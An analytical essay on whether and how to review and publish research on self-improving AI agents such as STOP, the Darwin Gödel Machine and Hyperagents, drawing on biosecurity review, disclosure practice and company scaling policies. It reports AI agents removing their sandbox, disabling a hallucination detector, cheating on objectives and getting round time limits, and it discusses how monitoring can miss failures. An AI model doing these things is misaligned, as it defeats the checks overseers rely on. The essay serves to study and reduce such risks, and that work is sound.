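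Counting the safeguards as a benefit is partly circular. A sandbox that contains the DGM offsets a risk the DGM created, so it is a net benefit only if it helps people make other systems safer. The comparison also leaves out the risk that AI development could outpace oversight, although the paper's safety section discusses threats to human oversight.

In an appendix, the team calls the ultimate impact of such technologies "deeply uncertain" and accepts that there are good arguments that they could do tremendous good or tremendous harm. Someone with this view can consistently favour publication, for example because they think a single paper makes little difference, but then the paper's benefits are probably small too.

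Even a rough estimate would make the claim easier to examine. Suppose that publishing brings a certain benefit B and has a probability p of causing harm H. Publishing is then worthwhile only if

p < B / H.

If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, the authors have to believe that its probability is below 0.1% to justify publishing. These figures are illustrative, but a stated ratio would give reviewers something specific to dispute. NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL don't ask for one on their forms, so authors normally leave it out.

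### Others will do it anyway

This argument is common in debates about whether a company or country should start recursive self-improvement, though the safety sections of the STOP, DGM and *Hyperagents* papers don't openly rely on it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes a version in which a team believes it has the purest motives and concludes that it must get ahead of its competitors.

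In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) uses a two-player game to examine when the argument works. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement and gets a benefit of 1 for starting. Each process started does expected damage r to both players. If neither starts, both get 0. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r.

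| Damage r | Payoff to each if both start | Payoffs if only one starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | Both start and are better off than if neither had |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | Both start and are worse off than if neither had |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | Neither starts |

The middle row, where r is between 1/2 and 1, is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. People often describe the AI race this way, but the description fits this game only in that range. Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so "others will do it anyway" is no reason to start.

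The argument is stronger when the damage overlaps. In Conitzer's extreme case, recursive self-improvement either ends humanity or doesn't, regardless of how many players start it. If both players start, each gets 1 − r. When r is 3/2, a player who expects the rival to start loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/2 by holding back, so starting is better. A player who expects the rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This game is a Stag Hunt, which has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the one in which neither starts.

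Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other does not protect the house by sitting in the dark. Conitzer's best explanation for how they could end up in this position is that they used to light tiny candles without trouble, kept the habit, and now have only large ones available. AI developers may likewise continue into recursive self-improvement because each is used to the others pressing on. In such a game, the prediction that others will go ahead can be self-fulfilling.

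Conitzer suspects that reality lies between full overlap and none. A small extension of the model covers the middle. Let a second process add a fraction s of the first one's damage. Joining a rival who has already started then changes a player's payoff by

1 − s × r.

When r is 3/2, joining is worthwhile if the second process adds less than two-thirds of the first one's damage. When r is 10, it has to add less than a tenth. The more dangerous recursive self-improvement is, the less danger a second project can add before the argument fails.

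Other models also cast doubt on the simple picture of a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value. The fact that many firms are racing is therefore weak evidence that racing is worthwhile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Its summary for general readers, *The Selfish Moratorium*, explains that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that self-interest can favour a pause. The model is limited because each player chooses only once and the loser of the race doesn't continue.

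These models concern building advanced AI, and publishing a paper is a much smaller step. If another group is about to publish the same method, a second paper adds little harm but also little public benefit. The authors' credit may shrink less than the public benefit does, but credit is a legitimate interest, not a safety argument. The prediction that another group will publish also needs evidence, such as a similar system from another group. The DGM team could have pointed to the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which appeared at about the same time.

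### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

| Paper | How the team described its safety position |
|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | Current models disable the sandbox in simplistic ways that are easy to detect |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The work is within safe research boundaries because of current models' limits and effective measures such as sandboxing |
| Hyperagents (2026) | The work is within safe research boundaries, with sandboxing and controlled evaluations, but these safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" |

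The DGM and *Hyperagents* papers both use the phrase "safe research boundaries", but the safety section of *Hyperagents* no longer cites the weakness of current models as a reason. In the version dated November 3, 2026, Zhang and colleagues also warn that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them. They suggest focusing less on absolute guarantees and more on how much trust people are willing to place in such systems.

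The safety measures changed less than the wording. All three teams used some form of isolation and discussed risks or failures in print, and the two later teams released their code and logs. The Hyperagents team restricted its agents more tightly, but it expects safeguards like sandboxing to come under strain.

Three papers are a small sample, especially since the DGM paper and *Hyperagents* share a lead author. The change in wording may reflect greater candour as much as greater danger. But if a sandbox was enough in 2025 partly because the models were weak, a team with stronger models needs either stronger measures or another reason to consider a sandbox sufficient. *Hyperagents* describes somewhat stronger measures but does not explain why they are enough.

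### Would any finding have stopped publication?

None of the three safety discussions specifies a result that would have led the team to withhold its paper or code. The teams may have had private limits, and presumably all of them would have reacted if an agent had escaped and attacked another computer, but readers can't tell what any such limits were.

The argument for seeing problems early can support publication whatever the results are, and the results then play no part in the decision. If GPT-4 had never removed STOP's sandbox, the method would have looked safe. It removed the sandbox in 0.42% of attempts, and the team treated this as a problem worth studying early. A rate of 42% would have made the warning more urgent and, by the same reasoning, publication more valuable. The DGM paper similarly presents the absence of harmful behaviour as reassuring and the agent that cheated as a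 lesson about badly chosen objectives.

Researchers can avoid this by deciding separately whether to report the failure and whether to release the method. A failure is a good reason to publish a report quickly, but it may also be a reason to hold back the code until someone has a remedy.

It is difficult to name limits in advance for recursive self-improvement as a whole. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to assurance that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured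 AI that acts in ways people can't understand.

It is easier to decide in advance what would justify pausing a small experiment, because its possible failures are more concrete. An agent might contact an unauthorised server, alter its logs or disable a check it was told to leave alone. An agent did disable such a check in the DGM's experiment on hallucinated tool use, and a team could have named that result beforehand as a reason to pause.

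### The critics and the charge of safetywashing

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, responded to the 2024 preprint on The AI Scientist. After reporting the runaway processes and other incidents, the preprint described "unexpected positive results from the lack of guardrails". Mowshowitz considers a sandbox the bare minimum for anyone who lets an AI write and run code, and he thought the developers took the incidents too lightly.

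The post overstates the danger when it treats the changed time limit as an AI deliberately removing a restriction, an interpretation that the released code does not support. Its complaint about sandboxing is still valid, because the team recommended a precaution it had largely not taken itself.

Mowshowitz also welcomed the incidents as harmless examples that foreshadow real problems, which resembles the STOP team's argument for early study. But he doubts that publishing an early warning with some advice is an adequate response.

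The post also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thinks it is fine to put performance ahead of safety while the risk is low, but warns that people may get used to doing so. Sandberg compares this with computing, where developers put capability ahead of security and later found security very hard to add. Conitzer's candle story describes the same kind of habit.

*Darwin AI Ward*, a hostile blog post about the DGM, is less careful than some other criticism. It complains that the system judges its own success and that its developers documented failures "while calling them features". In the main experiments, however, the scores came from benchmark tests, and the team plainly said that the cheating agent had failed to solve the problem.

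A more general criticism is **safetywashing**, a term modelled on "greenwashing". Ren, Basart and colleagues use the term in *Safetywashing* (2024) for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They tested 26 chat models to see whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined each model's scores on 12 ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical.

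MT-Bench, a test of how well models satisfy human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with model capability. Results could depend heavily on the measure chosen. Two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy itself. Resistance to prompts people wrote to bypass safeguards had a correlation of −31.4%, so more capable models tended to do somewhat worse. A developer could therefore raise some "safety" scores by training a larger model, while other safety problems remained or grew.

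Ren and colleagues suggest three causes: people assume that work by well-known safety researchers is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. People who use the term disagree about whether it implies intent, but a reader can check what a benchmark measures without settling that question.

The charge doesn't fit the main results of STOP, the DGM or Hyperagents, because none of the three teams presents better performance as a safety gain. It is more reasonable to raise it about the DGM's experiment on invented tool use. An agent that stops inventing test results is safer to rely on, but it is probably also a better programmer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* explains that a study can show a distinct safety gain if its safety measure improves by more than general ability would predict. The DGM experiment tested each agent on only three coding tasks, too few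 to separate a safety gain from an improvement in general ability.

### What the researchers can say in reply

The researchers can point out that no conference form required the STOP team to examine 10,000 edits or the DGM team to publish the code change that defeated its detector. The Hyperagents team released logs that include failures. Critics learned of most of these problems from the researchers. If disclosing failures brings mainly ridicule, other teams will have a reason to report less, and papers that omit their failures will look safer than papers that describe them.

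This gives critics good reason to credit the disclosure and focus on missing precautions and gaps in the argument. But it is not evidence that the work was safe, because reporting a failure reduces its risk only if someone acts on the report.

Zhang and colleagues also call for everyone with a stake in AI to discuss what counts as safe. Their paper gives people a concrete example to discuss. But releasing the code settles one of the questions, whether people should have it, before the discussion has taken place.

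### Lowering risk and lowering objections

A safety measure lowers risk if some specific harm would be more likely or more severe without it. If removing the measure would only make the paper harder to defend, it mainly reduces objections. This distinction depends on the measure's effects, not on why the researchers adopted it.

STOP's written warning, for example, could have reassured a reviewer and passed as a working safeguard if the team had not tested it and found no benefit. Nobody has run a similar test of the warnings that come with the DGM and Hyperagents code, so their effect on users is unknown.

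"Human oversight" is harder to judge. The DGM paper lists it among the precautions in its abstract, but states in an appendix that the system evaluates its modifications "without any human intervention". Both statements can be true, because the team monitored the agents' performance and code changes. Such monitoring can keep a harmful modification from spreading to later agents if someone reads the changes quickly enough and is ready to stop the run, but it doesn't prevent the modification from running once. To show that their oversight lowered risk, the researchers would need to report how soon someone read each change, who could halt the experiment, and whether anyone ever did.

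## Outside review and rules for stopping

Biologists, security researchers and AI companies have all had to decide who can halt a risky project, and when. The timing matters as much as the authority, because a reviewer can change an experiment while it is still being planned but can do little more than ask for edits or delay release once the paper is finished.

### How biologists review dual-use research

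US review of dual-use biology depends on federal money. Under rules that took effect in 2015, researchers who worked with any of 15 listed agents, such as the anthrax bacterium or dangerous strains of bird flu, had to tell their university if an experiment might have one of seven listed effects, including making an agent spread more easily. A university committee then decided whether the work was dual-use research of concern. If it was, the committee wrote a plan to reduce the risk. The funding agency had to approve the plan, and the committee reviewed it every year.

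The funding agency has the strongest veto because it can withhold the money. A university can also refuse permission, and a journal can turn down the paper. The government's expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, can only give advice. The rules don't cover institutions that take no federal money.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

The board's best-known case involved two teams that in 2011 altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both, but no federal rule yet required a dual-use review of their plans. Review began only after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

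In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The next month, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments that ended up lasting about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

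The revised papers made the danger look smaller. The board also had a practical problem, since nobody had a workable way to give the missing details to public health laboratories while keeping them from everyone else. A team that wanted to share a self-improving agent only with trusted researchers would have the same problem.

The pause held because few laboratories could do the work and most depended on a handful of funders. Neither condition applies to self-improving agents, which a person can build with a laptop and a cloud account.

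US policy has changed repeatedly since then. The government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and coronaviruses in 2014 and resumed in 2017, with an extra review by the health department. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline. Even a field with long experience of review can lack settled rules, and there is little direct evidence of how many accidents or misuses its reviews have prevented.

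Voluntary commitments have been less effective. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that more than 100 researchers endorsed a commitment to run safety tests before releasing biological AI models, but that developers had run such tests in fewer than 2.5% of releases.

Righetti and colleagues also tested whether others could recover details that researchers had withheld. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. An earlier team that included Black showed that further training could partly restore the ability this exclusion had removed, but kept its dataset private. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, then repeated the work over a weekend with the coding agent Claude Code, for about $760. When the agent found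 that the dataset was unpublished, it asked whether to contact the owners or rebuild the data from public sources. Lukosiute told it to rebuild the data, which it did.

The retrained model clearly improved on the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses could have been chance. Lukosiute also had training code that another group had published after the earlier team's work, so the experiment can't show how much of the saving came from the agent rather than the code. It does suggest that leaving out a dataset or a few steps protects less than it did in 2012, at least when the missing part can be rebuilt from public material.

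### Warning the people who can fix a flaw

Before publishing, Righetti and colleagues sent a draft to safety teams at AI companies, government bodies in the US, UK and EU, and several biosecurity experts. They offered to delay the article by up to 90 days if anyone needed the time. They took this practice from computer security, where it is called coordinated disclosure.

Usually, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it and sets a date for publication, often 90 days away. The company writes a patch and sends it to users, and the researcher then publishes the details. The deadline keeps the company from ignoring the report, while giving it time to send out a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

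This works because someone owns the program, it can be fixed, and users can install the fix. Bugs in a published scaffold, such as the leak of hidden answers in Hyperagents, meet these conditions reasonably well.

A method for making agents improve themselves has no such owner. If the DGM team had told every leading AI company about its archive of agents 90 days before publication, the companies could not have patched anything, because the method worked as intended, but they might have used it sooner.

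Early notice could still help if it went to people who measure or monitor. An evaluator could run the scaffold with a newer model than the authors used. A model provider could learn what self-modification looks like in its customers' traffic and decide which patterns to investigate. Neither step removes the risk, so the delay should end when the task is done rather than after a fixed 90 days.

### What AI companies have promised

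The companies most likely to use such methods have set their own thresholds for automated AI research. The table lists the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026 version, effective July 8).

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
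| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Stronger security, and a safety case before wide use inside the company |
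| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with security against better-equipped attackers |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in a way that probably reflects automation | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |

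Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together improve a model's training ninefold in a baseline year. At twice that rate, a year's improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table with an explicit instruction to halt, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a clear lead. Work can therefore restart because a rival has caught up, even if the danger hasn't changed. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

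The final decision also stays inside the company, and outside reviewers can comment but can't block a model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. He finds no hard commitments in the policy. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change from earlier, firmer promises as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when nobody knows exactly what the danger will look like, but it removes the main advantage of a stopping rule, which is that it binds people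 before they know what they would lose by stopping.

### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

In a stock market filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its own policy's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on expected future models and the overall pace of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was unsure.

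A forecast is a reasonable basis for such a decision, because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research that caused it has already been done. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become, and it kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts METR had seen.

Even past acceleration was hard to judge. Anthropic's public report in August described an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR found it plausible that it had. No one can measure acceleration well enough to apply a rule that depends on the difference between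 1.97 and 2.

Crossing the threshold did not stop development, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one planned measure, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, had already been completed in October. It is less clear whether the crossing made outside review compulsory. Anthropic requires such review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and by its own account no released model had crossed it.

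On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a costly step that the policy did not require, and Anthropic can also end it at its own discretion. The pause only partly addresses the risk, because automated AI research happens inside the company and a pause on general release does not by itself limit what researchers do with an unreleased model. The policy page, which Anthropic last updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current.

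### What METR found in the risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence on whether outside review improves a safety argument. They also show how a long, detailed document can fall short.

Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its section on misalignment made eight claims. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its methods would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment. The report also listed limitations and included Claude's own review of the assessment. It is much closer to a safety case than anything in the papers on self-improving agents, because it connects evidence to claims.

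Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

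A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities cannot be relied on once capabilities grow. The same is true of the DGM team's argument that current models were too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic could have reused more of its argument for the next model if that argument had relied on safeguards.

An earlier review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found more basic faults in Anthropic's February argument that the risk of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse and that its framing made the answers hard to trust. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low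 because of evidence from after the model's release, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

In both reviews, the reviewer accepted the conclusion but not the support given for it. Length was not the problem in either case. A useful test for any safety document is whether its evidence would have looked different if the risk had been higher. A staff survey with few respondents, or monitoring that misses things, might have given the same result either way. The DGM paper's one-sentence report of "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" has the same weakness.

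The reviews have limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could also redact or veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish is in a weak position if the findings are worse. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law to require other companies to do the same, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

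### Does the law reach an academic group?

Existing law mostly does not apply to a university team that publishes a scaffold. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used only for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market. The research exemption becomes harder to claim once a team publishes the code for anyone to use. However, the Act also generally exempts AI systems under a free and open-source licence, unless someone uses them for a purpose that is banned or high-risk, or that requires telling people they are dealing with AI. A licence that forbids commercial use, like the one for Hyperagents, may not count as open-source under the Act.

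The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to companies that train very large models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A scaffold is not a model, and the DGM's search did no training, so the computation it used does not count towards that limit. The team's model supplier may have duties under the Act, but only for its own model.

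California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar gap. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk, including risk from using models internally. The law does not cover an academic group that only calls such a model through its provider's online interface, because the group did not train the model.

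These exemptions are defensible, since few scaffolds are dangerous and compliance work could force a small group to close. But if a published scaffold makes an existing model much more capable, regulators have nobody to question between the company that tested the model without the scaffold and the user who eventually causes harm with it. Amodei's proposals wouldn't close this gap, since they concern frontier developers.

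### Which set-ups need stronger safeguards

A rule based on how a system is set up, rather than on its training cost or owner, could cover scaffolds. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) announced a project on self-modifying AI with the Future of Life Institute, supported by an $875,000 grant. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Jackson, discusses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

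Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish between spending more computing power on search within a fixed scaffold, rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model, and retraining the model while it is in use. This distinction could serve as a rough first classification. They also propose tracking whether the set of changes an agent can reach is growing. Such growth doesn't guarantee rapid improvement, so the check would raise some false alarms.

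On that basis, ordinary precautions are enough for an agent that retries a task in a fixed scaffold. A project needs a review once agents inherit changes to their own code, as in the DGM. It needs a stricter review if agents can also edit the rules that score or select them, retrain their model, or run without a planned end. The preliminary Hyperagents experiments with editable selection would need the stricter review, and so would Ouroboros, which runs in public with no end date.

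### A draft review for a project like the DGM

The following review is meant for a small team with one benchmark, a run of about 80 agents and a plan to publish the code. Its early timing comes from biology, its advance notice from computer security and its outside reader from METR's work.

**Before the run**, the team answers these questions in two or three pages:

1. Which files can an agent edit, and which limits sit outside them?
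2. Which networks, accounts and other people's data can it reach?
3. Which failures will the team look for, and how?
4. Who reads the agents' changes, how soon, and who can stop the run?
5. Which results would pause the run, and which would hold back the code?
6. Which models are later users likely to put into the scaffold?

The team dates the answers and gives them to the outside reader before the first agent runs, which fixes the limits in advance.

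The team measures a failure rate by generating 1,000 independent edits of the starting agent and searching them for removed limits and disabled checks, as Zelikman and colleagues did for STOP. At the 0.42% rate reported for STOP, the team would expect about four cases, which would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%. This estimate is rough, but much better than none. Planting a few faults in the edits would show how many cases the search misses.

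**It repeats the test with a stronger model**, preferably the best one publicly available. If the rate had risen tenfold, the team would expect about 42 cases instead of four and could hardly miss the change, but it could easily miss a doubling. The stronger model should also try to break out of the released version of the isolation, since that is the version users will get.

**A stopping rule** has to match the failure. One case is enough to stop if an agent contacts an unauthorised server or alters its logs. For a milder failure, such as removing a time limit that another program also enforces, stopping at the first case would halt many ordinary runs. If each edit independently has a probability p of containing the failure, the chance of two or more cases among 80 edits is

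1 − (1 − p)⁸⁰ − 80p(1 − p)⁷⁹.

| Rule | Chance of a pause if p is 0.42% | Chance of a pause if p is 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at the first case | 29% | 97% |
| Pause at the second case | 4% | 85% |

Pausing at the second case would therefore interrupt few runs if the failure is as rare as the team expected, but most runs if it is ten times as common. Edits in a real run are not independent, so a team should count an inherited fault once and treat the percentages as a guide.

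A stopping rule also needs a condition for starting again. For example, after a DGM agent disabled the detector for invented tool use, the team could have waited to resume until the evidence came from code that the agents couldn't edit. The same condition could apply to releasing the code.

**The outside reader** gets the logs as well as the paper. Anthropic's criteria for its own reviewers suit this role: relevant expertise, no financial interest or close personal ties, and incentives to be candid. The reader samples the edits, checks the failure count and writes a page on whether the evidence supports the safety claims. The team publishes that page with the code and can't veto it. The reader can't block the paper, but if they find that a result named in advance has occurred, the team's department or funder decides whether the code can be released.

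Several copies of an AI model would be a poor substitute for this person. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 coding tasks, and more than half failed on the same 23. Reviewers with shared blind spots can all approve the same bad change, as SICA's committee did.

### What it would cost

Ganesan's project used about $180 of model time and reported 104 runs, or less than $2 a run. The estimate below assumes $2 per edit, or $4 for the stronger model. Edits to a large coding agent could cost several times more.

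| Step | Staff time | Model use |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the run | 3 days | None |
| Failure rate from 1,000 edits | 4 days | $2,000 |
| Repeat with a stronger model | 3 days | $4,000 |
| Reading 80 edits during the run | 4 days | None |
| Outside reader and the team's reply | 4 days | None |
| Total | 18 days | $6,000 |

At $500 a day for staff, the review would cost about $15,000 in total, roughly two-thirds of the DGM team's estimate of about $22,000 for a single full run. The reader can go through the edits while the experiment runs but needs time afterwards, so the review would probably delay the code's release by three or four weeks.

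### Delay, gatekeeping and unequal burden

A young researcher can lose credit for an idea because of a month's delay, especially when another group has something similar, as happened with the DGM and SICA. The team can avoid most of this problem by publishing the paper first and the code later. Delaying the code doesn't reduce the risk from the idea itself, which spreads with the paper, but reviewers were unlikely to detect that risk anyway, since no reader can estimate it from 80 agents' logs.

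Gatekeeping is hard to avoid, and biology has dealt with it for years without solving it. Few people know enough about self-improving agents to review them, and many of those are competitors. A hostile reviewer could exaggerate a minor fault, while a friend chosen by the authors could approve everything. Publishing the reviewer's name and comments discourages both. A list of reviewers kept by a conference or funder would also help, although whoever keeps the list would have some power over which work looks respectable.

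The burden would also be heavier for independent researchers. A $15,000 review is a small expense for a company but more than 80 times what Ganesan spent on models. If applied strictly, the draft would push independent researchers out and leave the field to organisations that publish less. A project the size of Ganesan's could answer the six questions, set a stopping rule and find a reader with a few days' work. An evaluator or funder could measure the failure rate once for each major new model, using a standard scaffold, and let small teams cite the result. That figure would fit their systems less closely than one from their own tests, but most small teams now have no figure.
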